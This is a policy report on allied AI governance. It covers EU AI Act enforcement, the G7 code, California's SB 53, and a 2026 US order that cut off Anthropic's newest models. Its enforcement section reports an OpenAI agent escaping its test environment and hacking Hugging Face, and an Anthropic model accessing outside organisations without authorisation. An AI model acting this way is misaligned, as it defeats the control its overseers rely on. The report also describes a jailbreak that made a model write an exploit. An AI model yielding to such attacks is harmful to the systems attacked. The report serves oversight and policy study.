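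An article in Just Security proposes American standards for the models themselves, regardless of origin, with tests for jailbreaks, hijacking, backdoors and "ideological alignment with a foreign adversary". NIST could write these standards but could not make them binding. The article predicted that no Chinese model would come close to passing. GLM-5.2's results on hijacking make that prediction look less certain, which is a good reason to test models rather than judge them by nationality. The ideological test is not really neutral, however, because it covers only an adversary's propaganda. Allies could more easily share a test of how accurately any model answers questions on disputed subjects, in each country's own languages.

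A standard would have come too late to guide governments in the first weeks. CAISI published its DeepSeek results eight months after Italy's order, and governments could not have waited that long to act on the app. Australia's objection concerned Chinese law rather than the model, so passing every test would not have answered it.

Because GLM-5.2's weights are open, users can remove its safeguards, and a certificate for those safeguards would then mean little. It would be more useful to certify the hospital's whole system, including its filters and the limits on its agents, and to test separately what an attacker could do with the weights alone.

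Allies can at least warn one another about a new open-weight model early enough to repair vulnerable systems. AISI and CAISI published their joint results on Kimi K3 on 23 July 2026, four days before Moonshot's own deadline for releasing the weights.

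## The EU's binding model rules and the G7's voluntary reports

When allied governments judged DeepSeek separately in early 2025, two attempts at common rules for AI developers were already under way. The EU had passed its AI Act, which binds any company that offers a model in Europe, wherever it is based. The G7 had agreed on a voluntary code of conduct and was starting to collect public reports on how companies followed it. Both deal with the safety of the models themselves, which most of the restrictions on DeepSeek did not address.

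### What the AI Act requires of developers

The EU's AI Act came into force in August 2024, and its rules for general-purpose AI models have applied since August 2025. These models can do many kinds of task, like the ones behind chatbots. The Commission's guidelines suggest a rough cut-off of 10^23 training operations, which brings in many models far weaker than the most advanced ones.

Every developer of a general-purpose model must document at least the model's purpose, its training methods and the data used, as Aerdts told the Dutch parliament. The developer must also explain the model to companies that build on it, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The Commission wrote a standard form for this summary, in which developers list the main data collections, according to IDPC's *Commission presents template for General-Purpose AI model providers*.

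The Act imposes stricter duties on models with "systemic risk", meaning those capable enough to cause serious harm across the EU. It presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses this risk. The developer of such a model has two weeks to notify the Commission, and can try to show that its model is an exception. The 50,000 H100 chips that the American diffusion framework would have allowed a middle-group country could perform 10^25 training operations in about six days.

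The Commission can also add a model that used less computing if it is similarly capable, so the EU rules, unlike the American rule on weights, do not depend on a computing threshold alone. But the Commission has to notice such a model first.

Developers of a systemic-risk model must test it, including by trying to make it misbehave, and reduce the risks they find. They must also report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The European Commission treats different stages of development as the same model, so these duties would still apply to Heron after it is updated.

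JD Supra's *The EU AI Act* explains that the Commission has exclusive power to enforce the model rules and delegates this to its AI Office. This is an advantage over privacy law, which national regulators enforced against DeepSeek at very different speeds. Heron's developer would deal with one enforcer for all 27 member states.

### The Code of Practice

The Act contains little detail on how to test a model or when a risk is too high. The Commission therefore had independent experts draft a General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which it published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary. The chapters on transparency and copyright are for all developers of general-purpose models, while the much longer chapter on safety and security is only for developers of models with systemic risk.

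If Heron's developer signed the safety chapter, it would first write a framework explaining how it assesses risks and which it considers unacceptable. It would then examine each model for at least four dangers: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, help with cyberattacks, loss of human control over the model, and harmful manipulation of people. Outside evaluators would normally take part in the testing, but the developer could do without them if Heron were no more dangerous than a model already put through the process, or if it had searched and found nobody suitable.

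The developer would add safeguards until the remaining risk fell within its limits, and would withhold or restrict the model if it could not achieve this. Around the time of release, it would send the AI Office a report with the test results and its reasons for releasing the model. It would also have to guard the weights against outside hackers and its own staff.

The company sets its own limits, though. The code requires it to define them in advance and leave a margin for error, but does not set a pass mark. Two developers could get the same score on a test of biological knowledge, and one could release its model and the other hold back without either breaking the code. The AI Office can challenge a limit that looks too lax. Even so, the code is more like the inspection of a medicine factory than an aircraft certificate, because compliance mainly depends on whether the company has a sound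 way of making decisions.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the EU's code of practice in the summer of 2025. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act. No large Chinese developer was on the first list of signatories.

Signing the code is voluntary, but Meta still has to comply with the Act after refusing to sign. A company outside the code has to show the Commission another adequate way of meeting the same duties, and can probably expect more questions.

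### Enforcement since August 2026

The rules applied for a year before the Commission could enforce them. In March 2026, before enforcement began, an official said that larger companies had been hesitant to share information, including the compulsory summary of training data (Bertuzzi, 2026, *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance*).

On 2 August 2026 the European Commission gained the power to evaluate AI models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

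The Commission sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. According to Global Relay's *EU requests leading AI companies to detail security and copyright practices*, they went to more than 30 companies and covered safety and security as well as copyright and transparency. Developers of systemic-risk models got extra questions about their stricter duties. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents developers in the EU, had found the AI Office very cooperative until then. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* concludes that the office now expects companies to have their documents ready.

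Over the summer, an OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. An Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was "high time" for developers to get their advanced models under control. Cornelißen (2026) reported in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that Regnier also said the Commission could restrict, withdraw or even recall a model in extreme cases.

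Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but it judged them insufficient and sent formal requests. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) first reported the requests, and Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, adds what the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said about them without naming the companies. The requests cover security (including whether models run in environments they cannot escape), outside evaluation, and how developers monitor the use of their models.

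Lawyers question whether the Act covers these incidents. It exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and both incidents seem to have begun in tests. The Commission could reply that the exemption excludes testing in real-world conditions, and that an agent inside another company's network is operating in those conditions. But the drafters presumably had planned trials in mind, not escapes. If the exemption applies, the EU can regulate how a developer prepares a model for release but not an accident during that preparation.

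The AI Office also has few people for this work. Its model evaluation unit had 36 staff when the new powers began (Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Critics in Europe have complained about the pace and resourcing of enforcement (Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*). In late November the Commission was still questioning OpenAI and Anthropic, and campaigners were urging EU leaders to back full enforcement (Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

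Allies could help with the shortage. The Act (European Union, 2024) lets the AI Office appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf. In principle, some of these experts could come from an allied institute such as Britain's AISI. The EU would get experienced testers without negotiating a treaty and still reach its own verdict.

EU officials point to fines and bans as proof that the law is strong enough, according to Digital Journal's *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* (2026). The fines are the more credible threat, because a recall of Heron would take it away from European hospitals just as an order from Northland would, and the Commission knows that Europe has no equally good model to replace it.

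### Why a model gets no certificate

None of this produces a certificate. The AI Office may question the report on Heron or say nothing, but it does not declare that Heron meets the Act, so there is no approval for a hospital in Spain to look up or a regulator in Canada to recognise.

The Act does provide for certificates for some "high-risk AI systems", which are finished products or services with sensitive uses. Many developers may assess these systems themselves, but others must use an independent company called a notified body. If a manufacturer built Heron into a device that reads X-rays, a notified body would assess the device and could certify it for that purpose. The certificate would not cover Heron itself or any other product that uses it.

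There are sensible reasons for this. A hospital device has a known purpose, whereas nobody can list everything people will do with Heron. An official certificate might also make a developer or its customers less careful about a model that still changes every few weeks. As a result, however, even thorough EU supervision produces nothing that an ally can easily use.

A harmonised standard for general-purpose models would be more useful, because developers who follow it would get a "presumption of conformity" once the Commission publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. The Commission would then have to assume that they meet the duties the standard covers, unless it can show otherwise.

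Such a standard might specify how many attempts, and which tools, testers should give a model in a cyberattack test. If Heron's developer follows it, the Commission cannot object merely because it would have preferred another method. It could still act on evidence that Heron was dangerous, or ask about manipulation if the standard left that out. The Code of Practice gives weaker protection. Until a standard exists, signatories may rely on the Code to show that they comply, but it creates no presumption that they do.

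The Commission's main 2023 request to the standards organisations covered high-risk systems rather than general-purpose models, so the code may have to stand in for standards for some time. Allies could use that time to develop a shared standard through ISO and IEC, the two main international standards bodies, whose standards European organisations often adopt. If American, Japanese and European engineers agreed there on how to run a cyberattack test, the EU could grant its presumption of conformity to developers who follow the resulting standard, and Japan could refer to the same text in its own rules.

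The Act also provides for assessors outside the EU, but this does not help with frontier models. Under Article 39, a body in another country may do the work of a notified body if the EU has an agreement with that country and the body meets the requirements for European notified bodies or equivalent ones. Under the Act's preamble, the Commission should pursue mutual recognition agreements.

However, notified bodies assess high-risk systems and do not approve general-purpose models. With an agreement in place, a laboratory in Northland could certify the X-ray device for sale in Europe, but it could not certify Heron, because no European certificate exists for general-purpose models. The EU would have to amend the Act to create one. Until then, the EU can use Northland's test results only as evidence.

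### The G7's code of conduct

The G7's attempt, the Hiroshima AI Process, began under Japan's presidency in 2023. That September, ministers called a code of conduct for developers an urgent task for the international community, according to 内閣府's *Ｇ７広島AIプロセス 閣僚級会合の概要* (2023), a Japanese government summary. G7 leaders endorsed a code the following month.

The G7's code of conduct lists 11 actions for organisations that develop advanced AI. Several resemble duties in the AI Act, such as testing for dangers before and after release, protecting weights, publishing what a model can and cannot do, and sharing information about incidents. Others have wider aims, such as helping users recognise AI-generated content and working on problems like climate change and health. The code has no computing threshold, deadlines or penalties.

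Since February 2025 companies have been able to report on how they follow the G7's AI code of conduct by answering a long questionnaire. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, publishes the answers on its website but does not certify that they are true. The first round drew 19 organisations in April 2025, and a revised version drew 31 in October 2026 (春夏冬, 2026, *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢*). Seven were Japanese in each round, so the growth came from outside Japan.

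Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all took part in the first round. Their safety frameworks at the time show how well a reader could compare their answers on biological weapons, a danger that worried all three.

Anthropic set its limit at a model that could significantly help someone with a basic technical education make and use such a weapon. OpenAI considered a similar person but measured the help against the tools available in 2021. Google asked whether a model could substantially increase the ability of people with few resources to cause mass casualties. Each definition is reasonable, but a model could meet one and not the others. The companies also chose their own tests and danger scales. Readers can see that all three considered the problem, but they cannot compare the models to find which would help a terrorist most.

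Other respondents are even harder to compare with them. TELUS, a Canadian telephone company, also reported in 2025. It mainly uses other companies' models to build customer services, so it has good reason to write about privacy and wrong answers rather than nerve agents. Its answers may be useful to its customers, but a regulator would learn very little from a table that listed it next to OpenAI.

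Nevertheless, the reports are worth having. They cost governments almost nothing, and a company that has publicly described a procedure will find it awkward to drop it quietly. By August 2026, 69 countries and the EU had joined a "Friends Group" that supports the process. It is hard to imagine so many governments agreeing on the AI Act. If frontier developers were asked in the questionnaire to report the same few test results in the same way, the reports would be far easier to compare and could remain voluntary.

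### What the G7 ministers said in October 2026

The G7's digital ministers agreed in May 2026 to keep working towards a mutual understanding of how members assess AI risks, including cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, according to Digital Watch's *G7 agrees on the first common principles on protecting children online*. In June the leaders pledged closer coordination at their summit in Evian (techpartner.news, *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*, 2026). In September, after news of the escaped agents, Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said he had spoken with G7 counterparts about setting up an international organisation for AI safety (Karadeglija, *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*, 2026).

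The ministers met online on 20 October, and the result was more cautious. France, as chair, issued a chair's statement, which summarises the discussion and commits members to little. The statement named two groups of risks. One comes from flaws in the models themselves, including unintended behaviour that could lead to a loss of control, and the other from people who misuse models for cyberattacks or for chemical, biological or radiological weapons.

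Ministers discussed what developers could do at every stage, including before release. According to the statement, the discussion showed that approaches in the members' jurisdictions were converging. Methods are converging to some extent, since the EU's code and the big companies' own frameworks all use danger levels, tests and safeguards. There is less convergence on obligations. Virkkunen had acknowledged only weeks earlier that Washington opposed international regulation because it feared harm to innovation.

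The statement's most practical passage calls for a coordinated approach to identifying and understanding risks and incidents, and to sharing information about them. Governments can do this without agreeing on how strict to be. If Heron broke out of a test in Northland, Eastland would want to know which weakness it had used, regardless of either country's testing laws.

The statement mentions a dedicated high-level group only as one option for better coordination. The case for such a group is that the G7 splits the subject among four channels: digital policy, national cybersecurity agencies, financial supervisors and foreign ministries. If criminals used Heron to attack banks in several countries, all four might start work on the attacks separately, whereas a high-level group could put one set of people in charge.

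For the technical work, the ministers preferred existing bodies to new ones. They listed the network of government testing institutes, the international and European standards organisations, an OECD working group and the Hiroshima reports. 春夏冬 points out that this suits Japan, which can keep running its existing process and need not compete for influence over a new organisation. Using existing bodies also saves time. But none of them can require a company to hand over its test results, and among the G7's members only the EU has a law like the AI Act that can. Three weeks later, the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) again referred to a common responsibility for safe AI.

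### One safety framework under three sets of rules

Large American developers have to deal with California as well as the EU and the G7. The state's law SB 53, signed in September 2025, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Its main duties fall on developers with yearly revenue above $500 million. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would therefore count as a systemic risk in Europe but fall outside the Californian law.

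Comparing OpenAI's Preparedness Framework with the three sets of rules shows how much of the new rules a company had already covered voluntarily. OpenAI published the version used here in April 2025, before either the EU's code or SB 53 was final. The framework tracks three dangers: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. It describes two levels of each, "High" and "Critical". A model that reaches "High" needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" needs them during development too. An internal group reviews the evidence and advises the company's leaders, who decide.

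| What OpenAI needs | EU code | Hiroshima questionnaire | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danger levels | Can reuse the framework, but must add manipulation and say more about nuclear weapons and loss of control | Can reuse the framework | Can reuse the framework, but must cover smaller disasters |
| Safeguards and who approves them | Can mostly reuse the framework | Can reuse the framework | Can mostly reuse the framework |
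| Results for each new model | Detailed report to the AI Office | None | Public report with a summary |
| Incidents | Report to the AI Office within 2 to 15 days | Description of the company's procedure | Report to the state within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger |
| Copyright and labels for AI-generated content | Copyright in a separate chapter | Separate answers | None |

The framework supplies much of the material for all three. OpenAI could describe its "High" level for biology once and use the description, along with the same test results, in Brussels, in Sacramento and on the OECD's website. Running a cyberattack test properly takes much more effort than writing it up three times, so the duplication adds less work than a list of the rules might suggest.

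Some of the differences affect more than paperwork, though. OpenAI's framework covers "severe harm", which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. California's SB 53 covers incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. An attack that killed 200 people would meet the law's threshold for deaths but not the framework's. OpenAI would have to check whether its danger levels were strict enough for the smaller disaster, and might have to test for different things.

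OpenAI also stopped tracking persuasion as a separate danger in the 2025 version and left it to other policies, such as its rules for users. Harmful manipulation is one of the four dangers that every signatory to the EU's code must assess, so OpenAI would need new tests for Europe that SB 53 would not require.

The two governments also oversee models at different stages. SB 53 requires large developers to send the state a summary of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally, normally every three months. In Europe, lawyers still disagree on whether the Act covers models that have not been put on the market. Europeans might therefore benefit if California shared what it learned, although SB 53 lets the state keep much of it confidential.

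The differences are clearest in what companies must report after an incident. If OpenAI discovered on 1 March that a thief had copied the weights of its best model, the EU's code would require it to tell the AI Office by 6 March. SB 53 requires a report of stolen weights only if the theft leads to death or injury, so the company might not have to tell California. The Hiroshima questionnaire would not require a report at the time. If the thief were in Japan, the Japanese government would have to rely on OpenAI or another government to tell it.

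A common incident-reporting form would be a fairly easy place for the allies to start. SB 53 already lets California accept reports made under a federal rule at least as strict as its own, but not reports made under foreign rules. If the G7 agreed on one form and on what counts as an incident, a developer could send the same report to every government concerned.

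## The June 2026 US order that cut off foreign access to Anthropic's models

Under the EU and G7 rules, a developer may have to test a model, secure it and report accidents, but nobody has to keep supplying it. On 12 June 2026, three days before the G7 leaders met in France, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop foreigners from using its two newest models. Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign, so it switched the models off for all customers worldwide.

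### From release to shutdown

Anthropic had released the two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they share one underlying model and differ in their safeguards. Anyone could use Fable 5. An older model, Opus 4.8, answered requests for help with hacking or certain biology questions, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to selected members of Project Glasswing, a programme in which organisations look for software flaws to repair before attackers find them.

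Anthropic considers Mythos 5 better at finding and exploiting such flaws than any other model and all but the best human experts. Only the safeguards kept that ability from Fable 5's users. Before the launch, the US government, Britain's AISI, private testers and Anthropic's own teams spent thousands of hours trying to bypass the safeguards. None found a "universal" jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of hacking skills.

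Researchers at Amazon, whose cloud service also offers Anthropic's models, found something narrower. They got Fable 5 to point out several software flaws and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. According to the administration's account in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Amazon then raised the problem and Anthropic failed to take it seriously.

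Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's order reached Anthropic at 5:21 on Friday afternoon. It required Anthropic to get a licence before giving either model to a foreign national anywhere in the world, including foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restriction was necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which carries a Bloomberg report. Anthropic's older models stayed available to everyone.

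| From | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | The public, worldwide | Selected Glasswing partners |
| 12 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26 June | No customers | US organisations on a government list, including their foreign staff |
| 1 July | The public, worldwide | The same US organisations, with talks continuing about other partners |

### Why Americans lost access too

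Anthropic had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, and the order took effect immediately. An ordinary account shows an email address, a payment card and a rough location, which are not enough to tell whether a user in Chicago is an American or a Danish student on a visa. Business accounts are even harder to check, because one contract with a bank may cover thousands of employees from dozens of countries. Shutting everyone out was the only safe way to comply, because mistakes carried criminal penalties.

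Lutnick's second letter, on 26 June, avoided this problem by listing organisations instead of sorting individuals. Anthropic can check that an account belongs to a particular power company, and the letter also covered that company's foreign staff.

Americans therefore lost access only as a side effect of an order meant to cut off foreign users, including those in allied states. If Anthropic had been verifying nationality, Americans would have kept Fable 5 and the government would have had less reason to hurry. Allies should be wary of any plan for developers to start verifying nationality, since it would let Washington issue another such order with much less disruption to Americans.

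### The dispute over the jailbreak

On the day of the order, Anthropic said the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which amounted to asking Fable 5 to read some code and fix the flaws in it. The flaws found in the demonstration were minor and already known. Anthropic later tested other models on the cases in Amazon's report. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the same flaws, and every model Anthropic tried, including the older and less capable Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit.

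Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result. But if the result is right, the order did little to keep the ability described in Amazon's report from Chinese spies, who could have used Kimi. Anthropic also says that CAISI tested the safeguards in place before and after the order and found both sets extraordinarily strong. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, so Lutnick had experts who could have examined the jailbreak before the ban.

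Some observers suspected that the order was politically motivated. The National's *G7 pitches trusted partnership to AI chiefs* (2026) reports that Trump called Anthropic "radical left" and "woke" in a social media post. In February, he had ordered federal agencies to stop using its products. But politics can't be the whole explanation, because the government also asked OpenAI to hold back its next model, GPT-5.6, later in June.

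The government had a reasonable case for acting quickly. Amazon had found a gap within three days of launch, so larger ones might have existed. Anthropic itself expects that someone will eventually find a universal jailbreak, and anyone who found one for Fable 5 would have had much of what Mythos 5 can do. A public model can help many attackers before anyone notices. European regulators also grounded the 737 MAX on suspicion, but two aircraft had crashed by then, whereas Anthropic knew of no harm from any Fable 5 jailbreak.

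Part of the trouble was that nobody had an agreed way to say how bad a jailbreak is. Anthropic has since begun drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score a jailbreak on four points:

- how far it takes an attacker beyond tools that already exist
- how many different kinds of attack it helps with
- how little effort it takes to turn into a real attack
- how easily other people can find it.

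Amazon's method would score low on the first point if weaker models can do the same thing. It might score higher on the third and fourth, since asking a model to fix code takes little skill. Allies could share a scale like this fairly easily because it does not involve the user's nationality. They would still have to decide what score justifies withdrawing a model, and they should not leave that decision to the companies.

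### The legal instrument

The US Commerce Department can require a single company to get a licence for a certain export by sending it an "is informed" letter. The letter can be confidential and needs no warning, which makes it well suited to emergencies but hard for outsiders to check. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to (S&P Global, 2026).

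Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, identifies two legal grounds in Lutnick's letter. One is a 2018 law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a rule about exports that might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' hacking abilities gave the department a factual basis for worrying about those services. But it calls the worldwide ban unprecedented, because the second rule concerns particular countries and the letter also covered Canadians and Danes.

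It is also doubtful that using a model over the internet counts as an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that under American rules, a company that reveals controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States has "exported" it to that person's home country. But the company must actually release technology or source code, and someone who asks Fable 5 a question sees only the answer, not the weights or the code.

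The Commerce Department had itself told companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that letting customers use software remotely was not an export. Congress was also considering a Remote Access Security Act to give the department power over remote use, which suggests that the department did not already have it.

The government's best reply is probably that access might gradually give away the technology through distillation, in which a rival puts a huge number of questions to a model and trains its own model on the answers. The Harvard essay compares this to working out a program's source code from the version that runs on a computer. Engineers can sometimes do that, yet the rules on revealing technology to foreigners inside the United States exempt that version. It is hard to see why distillation should be treated differently, since both kinds of copying are laborious.

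Another possibility, suggested by law professor Alan Rozenshtein, is that some of a model's answers could themselves be controlled technology if they help someone build a controlled item. That might justify blocking those answers, but Lutnick's letter restricted the two models as a whole.

These objections are strong, but it is safer for allies to assume that Washington can cut off access again. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June to overturn the order, but the government withdrew it a week later, so a court may never rule on the objections. Members of Congress also wrote to the Commerce Department (Rep. Liccardo's office, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026), but they could not restore anyone's access. Congress might also pass the Remote Access Security Act, which would resolve most of the doubt in the government's favour.

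### How access came back

The letter of 26 June let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to the organisations named in an annex. Anthropic described them as US organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure, and *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) mentions large companies and government agencies. Lutnick kept the right to change the list at any time. Fable 5, the version with more safeguards, stayed blocked for four more days. Mythos 5 may have been cleared first because a short list of known users is easier to supervise than the general public.

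On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day. According to *Curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models lifted by US Commerce Department*, a Reuters report in the Jerusalem Post, Anthropic had agreed in return to look for and deal with security risks in the models, tell the government about malicious activity, and work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" for Mythos, Fable and future models.

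Anthropic also trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's method in more than 99 percent of cases. The filter blocks harmless coding requests more often too, so the settlement slightly inconvenienced users everywhere.

Anthropic says it made further promises to the US government. It will give officials earlier access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, along with their safeguards, and its engineers will help officials test them. It will report serious jailbreaks quickly and share its findings about attackers before publishing them. It will also set aside staff and computing power for joint research, and work towards a voluntary industry standard.

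Most of these promises are sensible, and many resemble the commitments in the EU's Code of Practice, but Anthropic made them only to the US government. The word "releases" matters most to allies, because it gives Washington a part in deciding when, and perhaps to whom, Anthropic offers its next model. The settlement gave regulators in allied states such as France and Japan no similar role.

### What allies lost

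Before the order, Anthropic had given Mythos to organisations in more than 15 countries, including some that provide health care, communications, power and water. The Jerusalem Post's *G7 leaders discuss plan to grant access to US AI models*, another Reuters report, says these organisations used it to scan their own systems for weaknesses. The EU was still asking for access to study the model. When Fable 5 returned on 1 July, Anthropic was still negotiating with the US government over its foreign partners' access to Mythos 5.

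It is hard to tell how much security these organisations lost. The order named only Mythos 5, so those that still had the earlier version of Mythos may have been able to keep using it. No source describes an attack that succeeded because a defender had lost the model.

*Beantwoording Kamervragen over het wereldwijd uitschakelen van Anthropic's Fable- en Mythos-modellen* (Aerdts, 2026) is the fullest official assessment from an ally. In it, the Dutch state secretary for economic affairs answers questions from parliament. The Dutch government had no warning. Members of parliament asked whether Dutch and European users had lost access through a purely American decision, with no European say or right of appeal. Aerdts replied yes and added that all other users had lost access too.

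Aerdts nevertheless rated the direct effect on Dutch competitiveness as low, because companies still had enough good models. Fable 5 had also been available for only three days, so hardly anyone could have come to depend on it. Losing a model that hospitals and banks had used for a year would be much worse. Aerdts warned that similar decisions might do more damage in future.

On cybersecurity, Aerdts cited independent research showing that other models can also find software flaws and that defenders often don't need the most advanced ones. But over time, companies without access could become worse at finding and repairing their weaknesses. The Dutch government also advises caution about relying on a non-European model for this work. The warning is fair, but it leaves a water company to choose between a weaker tool and one it might lose access to.

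### Data and continuity

Aerdts lists data sovereignty, continuity, confidentiality and strategic dependence as separate risks of using foreign frontier models. The June order was almost entirely about continuity. No American court demanded files and Anthropic did not move any data, so local servers and customer-held encryption keys would not have helped.

A copy of the weights in Eastland would have kept working, but its legal position would have been less secure. Lutnick's letter also required a licence for "re-export" and for transfers within a country. If using a model remotely counts as an export, as the US government seemed to believe, an Eastland company that ran Heron for local hospitals might have needed American permission to keep serving them. A hospital would have been safer holding its own copy than renting access from a local company.

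The settlement raised data questions, however. Anthropic keeps Fable 5 users' data for 30 days and has promised to report malicious activity to the US government. It may therefore pass on information about a suspected hacker in Rotterdam, or about a Dutch security researcher whose work looks like hacking, without waiting for a court order. A water company that scans its software with Mythos also has to reveal its weak points to an American company. Both issues would matter even if Washington promised never to cut off access again.

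### The "trusted partners" plan at Evian

The G7 leaders' summit opened in Evian on 15 June, three days after the shutdown. Delegates raised the shutdown with Lutnick around the opening dinner. Diplomats told Reuters about a plan to exempt "trusted partners", which could be countries or companies, from the ban. Al Majalla's *The G7 grapples with the politics of AI access* (2026) calls the plan a compromise between American restrictions and European pressure.

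Who got access would have depended on whether Washington trusted whole countries or individual companies. If it trusted the Netherlands, any Dutch hospital could have used the models. If it trusted companies one at a time, a large bank in Amsterdam might have qualified while a small hospital in Groningen waited, and the American government would have been choosing between Dutch organisations. But company lists are easier to supervise, and they would have let a well-run firm qualify even if its government did not.

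European leaders politely asked for access. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, said it was in the "mutual interest" of both sides for Europeans to use the best models safely. German Chancellor Friedrich Merz wanted the technology to be available to all countries but said Europe had to catch up. French President Emmanuel Macron was blunter, calling the American response "strictly nationalist", though he thought it a "good thing" that American officials recognised the dangers of frontier models, according to an Associated Press report in Newsday (2026). Stargardter (2026) reported in *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access* that he also argued nobody would buy American AI that might be shut off at any moment.

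The leaders put very little of this in writing. The G7's *Leaders’ Statement for a More Balanced, Durable and Resilient Growth* (2026) has one paragraph on frontier AI, in which the leaders ask finance ministers and central bankers to keep discussing its opportunities and risks, and the G7's cyber experts to share more information where appropriate. They also call on all countries to avoid "arbitrary export restrictions", but in a passage about energy and commodities. A diplomat had told Reuters beforehand that no statement on trusted partners was expected, according to The Star's *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models* (2026).

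At the closing press conference, Macron described a larger agreement in which several democracies would build a platform to set common standards for frontier models and share what they learned about cyber risks. Ministers would finalise the work in September (Macron (2026), in *G7*). Bitter (2026), in *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7*, likewise reports that leaders agreed on common standards for assessing AI models. Chatham House's *Macron’s Evian summit shows the limits Trump places on the G7* (2026) is more critical, noting that the summit did not address stronger public rules for AI or other countries' wish to control how they use American and Chinese technology, and that France had designed the agenda to avoid subjects on which Washington would not engage.

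These accounts are easier to reconcile if the plan had two parts. The part about common standards survived in a weak form in the chair's statement from the digital ministers' October meeting. That statement could not give any country a right to use a model.

It is unclear whether the part about access ever became a formal scheme. Lutnick's letter of 26 June used the phrase "trusted partners", but it referred to American organisations. The general ban ended four days later, which removed the most urgent reason for an exemption. In August, Aerdts said the Netherlands was working with EU partners and other like-minded countries to secure access to the AI it needs, but did not mention a trusted partner scheme. Allies therefore regained access to Fable 5 without any agreed rule for future cut-offs.

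### Washington's say over later models

The US government continued to influence who could use new models after it lifted the ban. OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 in late June to a small group of partners whose names it shared with the government, at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, supported safety testing but said, "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers."

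In July, CNBC reported that a new programme called Gold Eagle would make this more permanent. Quartz (2026) explained that a central government body would decide which partners could join a new model's launch. Anthropic's Glasswing partners and the members of Daybreak, a similar OpenAI programme, would need the body's approval. The White House called participation voluntary, but CNBC's sources disagreed, according to Constantin. Developers may not feel very free to refuse after seeing a competitor lose its best products for nearly three weeks.

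On 4 August the White House went through its framework for vetting new models with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others. Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that it did not plan to publish the document. An ally that can't see the rules for choosing partners can't tell whether its hospitals are likely to qualify or how they could improve their chances. There may still be good reasons to keep some tests secret, such as those involving weapons.

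This kind of control is less dramatic than the June order but may affect allies more. The order cut off models that people were already using, so customers, courts and foreign leaders noticed immediately. A German power company that officials leave off the list for a new model may never find out how close it came to getting access.

Some people close to Trump also dislike the new approach. David Sacks, Trump's former adviser on AI, warned that limiting access departed from the strategy of winning the AI race through innovation, according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026). American companies want foreign customers, and their complaints may restrain the government more than anything the G7 agreed at Evian.

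### An emergency measure or a reason to build at home

Many people in allied countries could accept the order as an emergency measure. Uljan Sharka, the head of the Italian AI company Domyn, said the US government had been "pushed and forced to take action" by Anthropic's own claims about how well its models find software flaws. The ban was short and ended after Anthropic closed the gap that Amazon had found. Anthropic agrees in principle that governments should be able to block unsafe models, as long as they do so through a fair and transparent legal process based on technical facts.

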